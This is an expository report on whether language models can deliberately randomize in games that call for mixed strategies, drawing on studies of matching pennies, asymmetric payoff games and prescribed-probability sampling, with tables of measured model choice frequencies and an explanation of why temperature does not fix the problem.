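# Whether language models can deliberately randomize when unpredictability pays

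## Why predictable play loses, and how a language model makes a choice

In some games and decisions, an agent does best when nobody can foresee its next move. If a tax office audits the same firms every year, the other firms learn that they can cheat, and if a shop holds its sale every January, customers learn to wait for it. In game theory, the solution is to choose at random, with suitable probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, the economist Foster (2026) gives random audits and random sales as examples and notes that such decisions are increasingly delegated to software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model's answers already vary from one run to the next, but this does not show that it can vary them on purpose, in the proportions that a situation calls for.

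### Two games in which every fixed plan has a counter

Matching pennies is the simplest game of this sort. Two players each hide a coin under a hand, heads or tails up, and uncover the coins together. One player, the matcher, takes a point from the other, the mismatcher, if the coins match and loses a point to the mismatcher if they differ. If the matcher always shows heads, a mismatcher who knows this can show tails and win every round. Always showing heads is a pure strategy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given situation. Showing heads on odd-numbered rounds and tails on even-numbered ones is also a pure strategy, since the round number determines the action, and it loses just as badly to anyone who has worked out the rule.

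Rock-paper-scissors adds a third option. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, paper beats rock, and identical moves tie. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Every move loses to another, so no pure strategy is safe from an opponent who can predict it.

A player can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the matcher shows heads with probability h, a mismatcher who always shows tails wins with probability h and loses with probability 1 − h, for an average of 2h − 1 points a round. A mismatcher who always shows heads averages 1 − 2h. One of these averages is positive unless h is one half, in which case the mismatcher averages zero whatever they do.

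The same argument applies to rock-paper-scissors. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who always plays paper averages r − s points a round, one who always plays scissors averages p − r, and one who always plays rock averages s − p. These averages add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when each probability is one third.

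Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points a round. (Always playing rock would earn the opponent 0, and always playing scissors −0.25.) The player randomizes, with no pattern from round to round, but still loses a point every four rounds on average because the probabilities are wrong.

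*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models in strategic games, formally defines the game theory terms for this calculation. A best response is the action that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy; here it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. With two players, that means each strategy is a best response to the other. Both games above have a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses every action equally often.

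A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent can earn by playing a best response to it. The equilibrium payoff is zero in both games, so the 50/25/25 player has an exploitability of 0.25, a player who always chooses rock has 1, and a player who chooses each move a third of the time has 0. Foster measures a model's exploitability by finding the opponent's best pure response to the model's recorded choices. A mixed response can't do better, because its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of pure ones.

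A cruder measure is the probability of the most likely move, which West and Potts (2025) call determinism in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. In rock-paper-scissors it ranges from one third to 1. It is easy to compute, but it doesn't fully capture how much an opponent can win. A player who plays only rock and paper, each half the time, has a determinism of 0.5, the same as the 50/25/25 player. But an opponent who always plays paper against this mix wins half the rounds and ties the rest, averaging 0.5 points a round instead of the 0.25 possible against the 50/25/25 player.

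Equilibrium play protects a player but doesn't take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing each move a third of the time averages zero, while always playing paper earns a full point per round. Exploitability measures exposure rather than actual losses, so always playing rock does no harm if the opponent cannot forecast it. Against an equilibrium opponent, every move earns the same average, so a single round's payoffs give no reason to prefer a random draw over rock. The only reason to randomize is that an opponent who could forecast the player's move could exploit it.

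The same logic applies to security. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) describe a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request, while an attacker who has watched its habits attacks one of them. The attacker's best choice is the server least likely to be inspected, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 minus that server's inspection probability. Inspecting each server a quarter of the time holds the attacker's success rate to 75%, the lowest possible. Three of Google's Gemini models were explicitly told to give each server an equal chance, but their choices would have let the attacker succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

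### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely token. A separate piece of software, the sampler, picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The calculation then repeats on the longer text.

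*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explains how the sampler draws a token. The sampler assigns each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, generates a number in that range, and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. If rock covers 0 to 0.5, paper 0.5 to 0.75 and scissors 0.75 to 1, the number 0.62 yields paper. The numbers are usually pseudo-random, which means that a fixed rule computes them from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who had the seed and could match all the other conditions could reproduce the draw, but for an opponent without the seed it is as good as random.

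To see what temperature does, suppose a model's scores for rock, paper and scissors are 0.69, 0 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives probabilities of about 50%, 25% and 25%, the same as the earlier player's.

| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability (points a round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0.50 |
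| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 0.12 |

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so most software simply picks the highest-scoring token at that setting. A higher temperature helps here only because the best strategy is to play every move with equal probability. Temperature never changes which options are more likely than others, so no setting could make this model play scissors more often than rock. In a real model, a very high temperature also raises the probability of tokens that aren't moves.

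Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer. The sampler also produces this reasoning token by token, and the answer depends on it. If the reasoning ends by recommending rock, the probability of rock at the answer is close to 1, so any variation between runs has to come from earlier differences in the reasoning. A model's overall probability of playing rock is therefore the average of its probability of rock after each reasoning text it might write, weighted by how likely that text is. Gu and colleagues avoided reading token probabilities at the end of the reasoning because the text may already determine the answer by then.

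Unless someone supplies a tool or puts a random number in the prompt, the sampler is a model's only source of chance. The model computes the scores by plain arithmetic, so the same text and the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) give the same scores. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the network as wandering at random between lines of thought.

At temperature zero that source of randomness is gone, and the same prompt gives the same answer, except that small numerical differences between runs can change the text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City.

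The cause is rounding. A server handles many users' requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Different orders round differently in the last digits. When Thinking Machines kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Other tests fit this account. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's output in one of four batch arrangements diverged at the 58th token from its output when the prompt ran alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of graphics chips can also change the output, and that higher numerical precision nearly removes the effect. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that the rounding matters only where the two leading tokens have almost equal scores. A model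 that scored heads and tails almost equally might therefore switch between them even at temperature zero, but how often it switched would depend on the hardware and other users' traffic, not on the probabilities that the game requires.

### Accidental variation and deliberate randomizing

Varied answers are therefore weak evidence of a mixed strategy. The sampler produces variation from whatever probabilities it receives, and those may reflect the training data or the wording of the prompt more than the situation. Gu and colleagues call the result an "illusion of stochasticity", in which the behaviour looks random but nobody controls its frequencies. In this report, randomizing is deliberate when the probabilities follow from the game or the instruction. This definition covers only how a model behaves, not what it experiences.

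A model's choices can match the equilibrium on average and still be predictable. Foster had six models play matching pennies under prompts that listed the two actions in either order. In the symmetric version of the game, Google's Gemma 4, playing as the matcher and writing reasoning text first, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. The other five models did so at least 96% of the time. Because the order varied, each action came up about half the time across all the prompts, which is the equilibrium share, but an opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

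A better test is to change the game and measure how often the player then chooses each action. If new rules lower the right probability of an action from 50% to 10%, a player who randomizes deliberately chooses it less often. Changing only the order of the options should not affect how often the player chooses each one.

Passing this test without a tool is harder than it sounds because the model has to shape its token probabilities so that the sampler picks each action at the intended rate. Tokens do not match actions one to one. In an example from Gu and colleagues, "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the choice between them comes at a later token. Different tokens can also stand for the same move, so West and Potts had to add up the probabilities of all the tokens for rock to find out how likely a model was to play it.

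### The steps that deliberate randomizing needs

Foster divides the task into selecting a mix and implementing it. Dividing it into four steps makes it easier to see where a model goes wrong, because each step can fail while the others succeed.

1. See that randomizing pays. The model has to recognize that a forecast of its choice would help the opponent. If it treats rock-paper-scissors as a question with one best answer and settles on rock, it can lose a point every round.
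2. Choose the probabilities. These follow from the payoffs. They are equal in the two games above, but many other games call for unequal ones. A flawless draw from the 50/25/25 mix still gives away 0.25 points a round.
3. Make the draw. The actions have to come out at the chosen rates. A model that decides on equal thirds but in fact plays rock 60% of the time, and the other two moves 20% each, can lose 0.4 points a round. Experimenters isolate this step with prescribed probabilities: the prompt itself gives the probability of each answer, and the model only has to carry it out.
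4. Leave no pattern that an opponent can learn. Over many rounds the choices should be independent draws, in which earlier results tell nothing about later ones. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each exactly a third of the time and loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the cycle. Milder habits cost something too. Someone who switches between heads and tails in 80% of rounds shows each side half the time, yet an opponent who bets on the switch wins four rounds in five, a gain of 0.6 points a round.

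If a player carries out all four steps correctly and the opponent cannot see the draw itself, the opponent averages zero in either game, no matter how many rounds they have watched.

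## Seeing that a game calls for randomizing, and choosing the probabilities

Ordinary matching pennies is a poor test of whether a model can work out how to randomize. Textbooks cover the game and give its answer, equal chances of heads and tails, so a model can repeat that answer without calculating anything. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, asked a small open model, Mistral v0.3, for the equilibrium, and it correctly gave 50% heads and 50% tails. When Silva asked it to play, it chose heads in 77.9% of 1,000 runs. Telling it to play according to the equilibrium raised the figure to 81.6%.

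Silva then asked the model to write its choice as Python code. The computer would make the draw, so the model only had to set the probabilities. For ordinary matching pennies, it correctly wrote code that picks heads or tails with equal probability. Silva next raised the matcher's prize from 1 point to 7 when both coins show heads. The model played the mismatcher, who should now show heads only a fifth of the time, but it wrote the same 50/50 code. It made a similar mistake in a version of rock-paper-scissors where paper's win over rock counts double. The right mix is a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors, but the model's code played each move a third of the time.

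Mistral v0.3 is long out of date, but changing a prize is still a good way to tell calculation from recall.

### A larger prize that should not change Row's choices

Foster uses a version of matching pennies that the economists Goeree and Holt tried on human subjects in 2001. One player, Row, picks Top or Bottom, while the other, Column, picks Left or Right. Row does better by matching (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column does better by mismatching. With a base prize of $100, the payoffs are:

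| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k × $100, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8, so Row's prize for matching on Top is $200, $400 or $800. No other prize changes.

It is tempting to think that Row should play Top more often as the prize grows. To see why that is wrong, start from the fact that every pure strategy has a counter here, so both players must mix in equilibrium. A player only mixes willingly if both actions earn the same on average; otherwise they would always take the better one. Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column's average earnings are:

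Left: 100p + 200(1 − p) = 200 − 100p

Right: 200p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 100p

These are equal when p is one half. The multiplier appears in neither line, because Column's prizes don't depend on it. Row therefore plays Top half the time whether the big prize is $200 or $800.

Now let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's average earnings are:

Top: 100kq + 100(1 − q)

Bottom: 100q + 200(1 − q)

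These are equal when kq = 1, so Column plays Left with probability 1/k, which is 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for k = 2, 4 and 8.

Each player's mix depends on the other's payoffs because it has to leave the other player with nothing to gain by favoring one action. Suppose that k is 8 and Row starts playing Top 70% of the time. Column would then average $170 from Right and $130 from Left, and would switch to Right altogether. Row would then get $100 from Top and $200 from Bottom, and would want to play Top less often. At equilibrium, Column plays Left just rarely enough that Top, despite the $800 prize, averages no more for Row than Bottom. Row still benefits from the larger prize, averaging $187.50 a game at k = 8 against $150 at k = 2, but doesn't play Top any more often.

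As k rises, a model that follows its own prizes will therefore play Top more often as Row, whereas one that works out the equilibrium will keep playing it 50% of the time. As Column, a model that works out the equilibrium will halve its use of Left each time k doubles, even though its own prizes have not changed.

People tend to choose the action that offers them the larger prize. According to Foster, 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose Top in the game with k = 8. This own-payoff effect isn't always a mistake in a one-off game, since Top earns more than Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than 12.5% of the time. But a Column player who correctly expects Top can play Right and collect $200 every time, $50 more than at equilibrium.

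### What six models chose

Foster gave this game to three models with downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt described a single simultaneous choice against "another participant" and listed both players' earnings for every outcome. It didn't mention probabilities or suggest randomizing.

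Foster labeled the actions with neutral letters and wrote twelve versions of each prompt to separate strategy from a habit of favoring a particular letter or position. The versions used three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), with each letter standing for each action in turn and each action appearing first in half of the versions. Every reply came from a fresh conversation. Across the three base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000, each downloadable model gave 1,440 replies per role and value of k, and each commercial model gave 360.

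With reasoning text switched on, the models chose as follows.

| | Row: Top, k = 4 | Row: Top, k = 8 | Column: Left, k = 4 | Column: Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
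| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

The six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when playing as Row at k = 8, about as often as the human subjects did. Over the whole range of k, each doubling of the prize raised the share of Top by 23 to 25 percentage points on average, whereas in equilibrium the share would not change. Multiplying every prize by ten changed each model's average share of Top by at most 4.4 points, so the size of the stakes mattered much less than their ratio.

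Most of this play was close to a pure strategy. On 65 of the 72 different Row prompts at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies.

Gemini at k = 4 is the exception. It chose Top 63.9% of the time, and its answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same. But it wasn't playing the equilibrium either, because it chose Top 98.9% of the time when k doubled. Foster read 20 summaries of Gemini's reasoning from the games with k = 4 and k = 8, ten for each role. In eight of the ten Row replies, Gemini judged Left likely enough to make Top worthwhile. In the other two, it predicted that Column would expect Row to chase the large prize, so it chose Bottom. In this small sample, Gemini's choices varied because its predictions about Column varied, not because it was trying to be unpredictable.

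Behavioral economists describe this style of play with level-k models (this k is unrelated to the prize multiplier). A level-1 player assumes that the opponent picks each action half the time and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. At the $800 prize, a level-1 Row chooses Top because it expects $450 from Top, the average of $800 and $100, and only $150 from Bottom. A level-2 player assumes that the opponent is at level 1, so a level-2 Column expects Top and plays Right. Foster found that Gemini's Row replies fitted level 1 and its Column replies fitted level 2. Foster also read six Qwen3.8 replies for each role, and five of the six followed the same steps.

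The two forecasts contradict each other. As Row, Gemini forecast that Column would play Left fairly often, but as Column it never played Left. If Gemini played itself at k = 8 with a $100 base prize, the Row copy would average about $101 a game, compared with $187.50 in equilibrium.

The resemblance to people also calls for caution because the models may be recalling the published experiment. At the $100 base prize, Goeree's or Holt's name appeared in Gemini's reasoning summaries for 42% of its Row replies at k = 4 and 27% at k = 8. The names almost never appeared in the other models' reasoning, so there is little sign that those models were recalling the study, though a model can draw on a paper without naming it.

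### Shares that look right for the wrong reasons

In the Column role, Haiku and Gemma 4 played Left 15% to 19% of the time. Their shares hardly changed between k = 4 and k = 8, although the equilibrium share halves from 25% to 12.5%. Foster read 20 of Haiku's Column replies and 10 of Gemma's, chosen so that half came from each action. In most replies that ended in Right, the model had worked out the equilibrium mix and then picked the likelier action instead of randomizing. In those that ended in Left, it treated the two actions as tied and picked the one with the higher combined earnings for the players. A mixture of these two rules produced a share near the target, but neither rule yields a probability of 1/k.

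Nemotron's 47% arose because the model chose whichever action was listed first in 95.5% of its Column replies, and each action was listed first half the time. Across all six models, Foster's tests rejected the equilibrium probability in all 24 combinations of model, role and prize at k = 4 and k = 8.

At k = 2 every model's pooled share was close to the equilibrium figure of 50% in both roles, but this is not evidence of mixing. Top against Left pays the same as Bottom against Right, so swapping the names of both players' actions gives the same game. A prompt that calls Top "J" and lists it first is therefore word for word the same as one that calls Bottom "J" and lists it first, yet the answer "J" counts as Top in one case and as Bottom in the other. The pooled share will be near 50% whatever the model does, even if it nearly always picks the first-listed action, as all six models did in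 the Row role.

Gemini came closest to real mixing when it played as Column at k = 2. Two of its replies to the same prompt agreed only half the time, as two coin flips would, and Foster's test at the $100 prize found no clear difference between the twelve versions. But with ten replies per version, that test could miss a moderate bias. And when k rose to 4, Gemini stopped playing Left altogether instead of playing it a quarter of the time.

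Foster also had the three downloadable models answer at once, without reasoning text. Their overall shares again hid habits that have nothing to do with the game:

- Nemotron played Top 54% to 55% of the time as Row, close to the equilibrium's 50%. But over the whole game it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its letter was Z than when it was W.
- Qwen3.8 played Top about 65% of the time as Row, and chose an action 29 points less often when its letter was J than when it was F.
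- Gemma 4, playing Row at k = 4 with a $100 base prize, chose Top in every reply when the prompt listed it first and in none when the prompt listed it second. At k = 8 the prize overcame the listing order, and it chose Top in 97.2% of replies across the three base prizes.

Raising the temperature moved choices toward equal shares regardless of the equilibrium. As Column at k = 8, Gemma chose Left 28.1% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 31.7% at 1.5, which is further from the equilibrium share of 12.5%.

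### Offering the model a random choice

A model that always plays Top may not recognize that randomizing pays, or it may recognize this but have no good way to make the draw. Foster's prompts without a random-number tool can't fully distinguish these explanations. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, distinguishes them by making the draw for the model and checking whether the model uses it.

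The game comes from an old Chinese story about the horse races of Tian Ji. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players pick an unused horse at the same time. The player with the faster horse earns a point, or the players split the point if the speeds are equal. The player with more points wins the tournament.

A player who predictably runs their horses from fastest to slowest can lose six of the seven rounds, because an opponent can send the slowest horse against the 7, then the 7 against the 6, the 6 against the 5 and so on. In equilibrium, each player picks among their remaining horses with equal probability in every round. Yang checked this numerically. It holds because if one player's horses come out in random order, the seven pairings are random whatever order the other player chooses, so no plan does better than any other. The rules don't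 make this equilibrium obvious, which is why Yang preferred the game to a simple and well-known one such as rock-paper-scissors.

Before each round, the software privately offered each model a horse drawn at random from those the model had left. The model could take the offer or choose for itself. Yang scored each tournament with a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the moves fit a model that usually takes the offered horse than one that ignores the offer. With seven horses left, taking the offered horse multiplies the odds in favor of randomizing by 4.6, and picking another multiplies them by 0.4.

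Five models played ten tournaments in a row against each other and against copies of themselves. Yang classed Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini as weak, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning switched off) as strong. Yang used three kinds of prompt: one with the Tian Ji story and encouragement to use clever strategies, one with only the rules, and one stating that choosing uniformly at random is the equilibrium.

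The weak models mostly ignored the offered horses under all three prompts. Doubao kept sending out its fastest horses early and did not adapt over the ten tournaments. The strong models often took the offer when the prompt stated the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. The Tian Ji story sometimes led them to return to fixed plans. Under that prompt, o4-mini first guessed that random choice was the equilibrium, but in later rounds it doubted this and speculated that the best strategy might be more complicated.

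These results show that some models will randomize when someone else tells them the right probabilities and makes the draw, but not that they can recognize the need themselves, since the prompt that worked best revealed the answer. Yang's measure also doesn't distinguish a model with a fixed plan from one that randomizes in its own way without using the offered horse.

Against weak opponents, the strong models stopped randomizing and exploited the patterns they saw. Yang counts this as abandoning the equilibrium, but it is sensible because equilibrium play earns nothing extra from a predictable opponent. The strong models did win more tournaments. However, each pair played only ten tournaments, which is a small sample, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

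### The same kind of problem in different words

The wording of a problem can affect whether a model arrives at a mixed strategy. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave three problems to five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

One problem had no opponent. A laboratory is measuring how active two genes are by counting fragments of genetic material, called reads. One read fits genes A and B equally well. So far, 1,000 reads have clearly come from A and 1,500 from B, and the model must assign the ambiguous read so that the totals reflect the true levels as closely as possible. The model should choose A with probability 40%. If a laboratory had 1,000 such reads and assigned them all to B, gene A's share would fall from 40% to about 29%.

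All five models worked out the 40% figure but then almost never answered A. When Yang and Zhang changed the counts so that A became the more likely gene, the models answered A almost every time. The models had identified the need to randomize and found the right probability, but they failed at the later step of drawing an answer with that probability.

A second problem was a zero-sum version of matching pennies in which the model was the matcher. The winner of a round gained $1.50 if the model picked heads and $1.00 if it picked tails. In equilibrium, the matcher picks heads only 40% of the time, even though heads carries the higher stake. The opponent then averages zero whichever side it picks, because 40% of $1.50 equals 60% of $1.00.

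Yang and Zhang report that the models could again state the right strategy but didn't follow it. As they varied the payoffs to change the right probability, Gemini and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one answer to the other. The other three models' answers were more erratic and matched neither a sudden switch nor the equilibrium.

In the third problem, the model runs a startup facing a large rival that wants to drive it out of the market, and each firm must choose a luxury or an affordable product. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both firms choose the same. Assuming the rival only wants to keep the startup's earnings down, the startup should choose luxury 60% of the time. It then averages $6 million whatever the rival does.

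In this setting the models were much less likely to consider a mixed strategy. Yang and Zhang give one reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro as a typical example. Gemini reasoned that "affordable" was the obvious choice because of the $15 million prize, so the rival would block it by choosing "affordable" too, and the startup should therefore choose "luxury". It did not go on to consider that a rival who followed the same reasoning one step further would also choose "luxury" and leave the startup with nothing. Each further step reverses the previous answer, so the startup needs to make its choice unpredictable.

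The business problem differs from matching pennies in more than wording, though. The prompt gives the rival's aim but not its payoffs, so the model has to infer that the game is one of pure conflict. The startup also wins by mismatching, whereas in matching pennies the model won by matching. The comparison suggests that models find the mixed solution less readily in an unfamiliar business setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the story.

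*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) shows a sharper contrast between a familiar game and unfamiliar ones. The study is mainly about the prisoner's dilemma, but four older open models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, also played 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves. The prompt named the game and gave its only equilibrium, 50/50, so the models didn't have to work out the probabilities.

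The researchers measured how far the two players' overall frequencies were from equilibrium. A score of 0 is an exact match, and the maximum in matching pennies is 1, which occurs when each player always chooses a single action. When the models answered without reasoning text, the three larger ones averaged 0.06 or less. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, averaged 0.43, about the score if each player chose one side 70% of the time or a little more.

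The larger models got their good scores by switching frequently between heads and tails. At temperature zero they alternated perfectly, in step with each other, so the matcher in two of the pairs won all 50 rounds. Both players had used each side exactly half the time, so the distance from equilibrium was zero.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then randomly generated twelve two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed. They called the actions Circle and Square, gave the games no familiar name, and left the models to find the equilibrium. At the study's usual temperature of 0.7, every model's average distance was at least 0.11 in every game, and most of these averages were above 0.4.

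## Drawing a single answer at given probabilities

In Yang and Zhang's gene problem, five models worked out that they should answer A 40% of the time and then almost never answered A. To test only whether a model can draw an answer at given probabilities, researchers state the probabilities in a prompt, send it many times in separate conversations, and count the answers.

Earlier studies asked models for random numbers and coin flips. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports that Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found that models did not always produce uniform random sequences when asked, and that Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) found that some models' coin flips were far from random.

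### A step instead of a slope

Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of 1s stayed near zero for values of p below one half and near 100% for values above it, whereas following the instruction would have made the share rise steadily with p. When told to answer "1" 45% of the time, it did so in 2 of 100 replies.

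All eight models tested behaved this way, so a request for "1" 49% of the time produced "0" almost every time. A model that behaves this way in a game follows a pure strategy for almost any mix it is told to use.

Foster ran a similar test with letters. Each prompt listed two letters and instructed the model to choose one of them (the named letter) with a stated probability and "the other letter" the rest of the time. Three downloadable models answered without writing any reasoning first, at a temperature of 1. Each gave 480 replies per probability, with the named letter listed first in half of the prompts. The table shows how often the models chose the named letter.

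| Prescribed probability of the named letter | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.8 | Nemotron 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 18% | 56% |
| 10% | 0% | 12% | 65% |
| 25% | 0% | 21% | 69% |
| 33% | 0% | 31% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 66% | 81% |
| 67% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| 75% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
| 90% | 100% | 89% | 90% |
| 99% | 100% | 97% | 89% |

Gemma 4 showed the same step as the models in the earlier test. Qwen3.8's rate of choosing the named letter rose more gradually with the stated probability and was nearly right at 10%, 33% and 90%. But it chose that letter more often when told 1% than when told 10%, and equally often when told 67%, 75% and 90%. Nemotron favored whichever letter the instruction named, choosing it in more than half of its replies even when told 1%.

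When people have to guess which of two events will happen next, and one of them happens 70% of the time, they often guess it about 70% of the time. They would be right more often if they guessed it every time (70% against 58%). Foster points out that Gemma makes the opposite mistake. It always gives the likelier answer, which would be sensible if it were guessing an outcome, but it was told to match the given probabilities.

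With three options, the models no longer all chose the most likely one. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40% and varied that of "2", with "0" getting the rest. When "2" had 10%, "0" was the most likely answer at 50%, but how often models chose it ranged from 0% to 100% across five models. Yang and Zhang suspected a bias against the digit 0, against the last-listed option, or both.

### The right description and the wrong draw

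A model might fail these tests because it misreads the instruction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) checked for this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at a temperature of 1.

When asked to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. A correct sampler would have answered B about 60 times. When the two probabilities were swapped, GPT-4o answered B all 200 times. It therefore used the probabilities in the prompt only to decide which single answer to give.

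Another prompt asked for 1 or 5 with equal probability, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o gave the same permitted number in all 200 calls, so it followed the exclusion but not the even split.

Finally, they asked the model to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it. In a single reply, it correctly gave 70% for A and 30% for B.

Jang and colleagues measured the difference with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Always answering A when the target is 70% A and 30% B gives (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. Across five targets, GPT-4o's single answers had an average distance of 0.52 from the target. When the model wrote down the probabilities and an ordinary program made 200 draws from them, the average distance was 0.03, no more than chance would produce in that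 many draws.

The prompt already contained the probabilities, so GPT-4o only had to copy them to describe the distribution. This comparison therefore shows that the model could read the target distribution, but not that it could have worked one out.

A second experiment avoids this objection by using distributions that the prompt did not supply. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each with answers on a five-point scale. In one condition, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 imaginary respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated in a single reply how the whole population would answer. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the pooled individual answers and 0.22 for the single estimates. Matching the imaginary respondents to the people who had answered each question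 did not help.

When they repeated some of these calls 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57 of 100 combinations of respondent and question. This alone isn't necessarily an error, since a real person might do the same. But many people with different opinions share the same six demographic facts, and the pooled results show too little of this variety.

Rewording the request didn't solve the problem either. In the five-target test, Jang and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o its own skewed results, apologizing for unclear instructions, attributing the fault to another assistant, naming the bias, and supplying 20 example answers in the right proportions. The average distance stayed between 0.47 and 0.52. Naming the bias cut the distance on the 70/30 target from 0.30 to 0.125, but raised it on two of the five-option targets.

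GPT-4o is old, so the results for five other models matter more. The table shows how often each model gave its most common answer in 200 calls.

| | 70/30 | 50/30/20 | Equal chances, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 94.5% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 98.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 66% | 61% |
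| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 72% | 86% |

GPT-5.4 varied its answers much more than GPT-4o did and came fairly close to a 70/30 target. But it did badly on 50/30/20, so its success on the first target doesn't carry over to similar ones. Gemini 3 Flash also had one good result, on an even coin flip, where it was off by only about 5 percentage points. All five newer models could produce lists of 20 answers in nearly the right proportions, although the answers in a list are not independent draws.

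### Why a higher temperature does not help

A natural remedy is to raise the temperature. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o's token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface can report, to measure how high it would have to be.

Only the difference between two tokens' scores affects how often one comes up relative to the other. From the softmax formula:

probability of A / probability of B = exp((score of A − score of B) / T)

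For a 70/30 split, A has to be 7/3 times as likely as B. At a temperature of 1, this means the score of A should exceed the score of B by the natural logarithm of 7/3, which is about 0.85. In GPT-4o, the gap was 14.75, so at this temperature the model would answer B about once in 2.5 million calls. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI's interface allows, it would answer B about once in 1,600 calls. Getting B 30% of the time would take a temperature of about 17.

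The instruction widened the gap between the top two scores, so GPT-4o's answers varied less. When the prompt offered A and B without probabilities, the gap was 6.50, and stating the 70/30 target more than doubled it. For a target with five unequal options, the top two scores were tied without the instruction and more than 16 apart with it. Jang and colleagues infer that the model treats the stated probabilities as indicating one correct answer.

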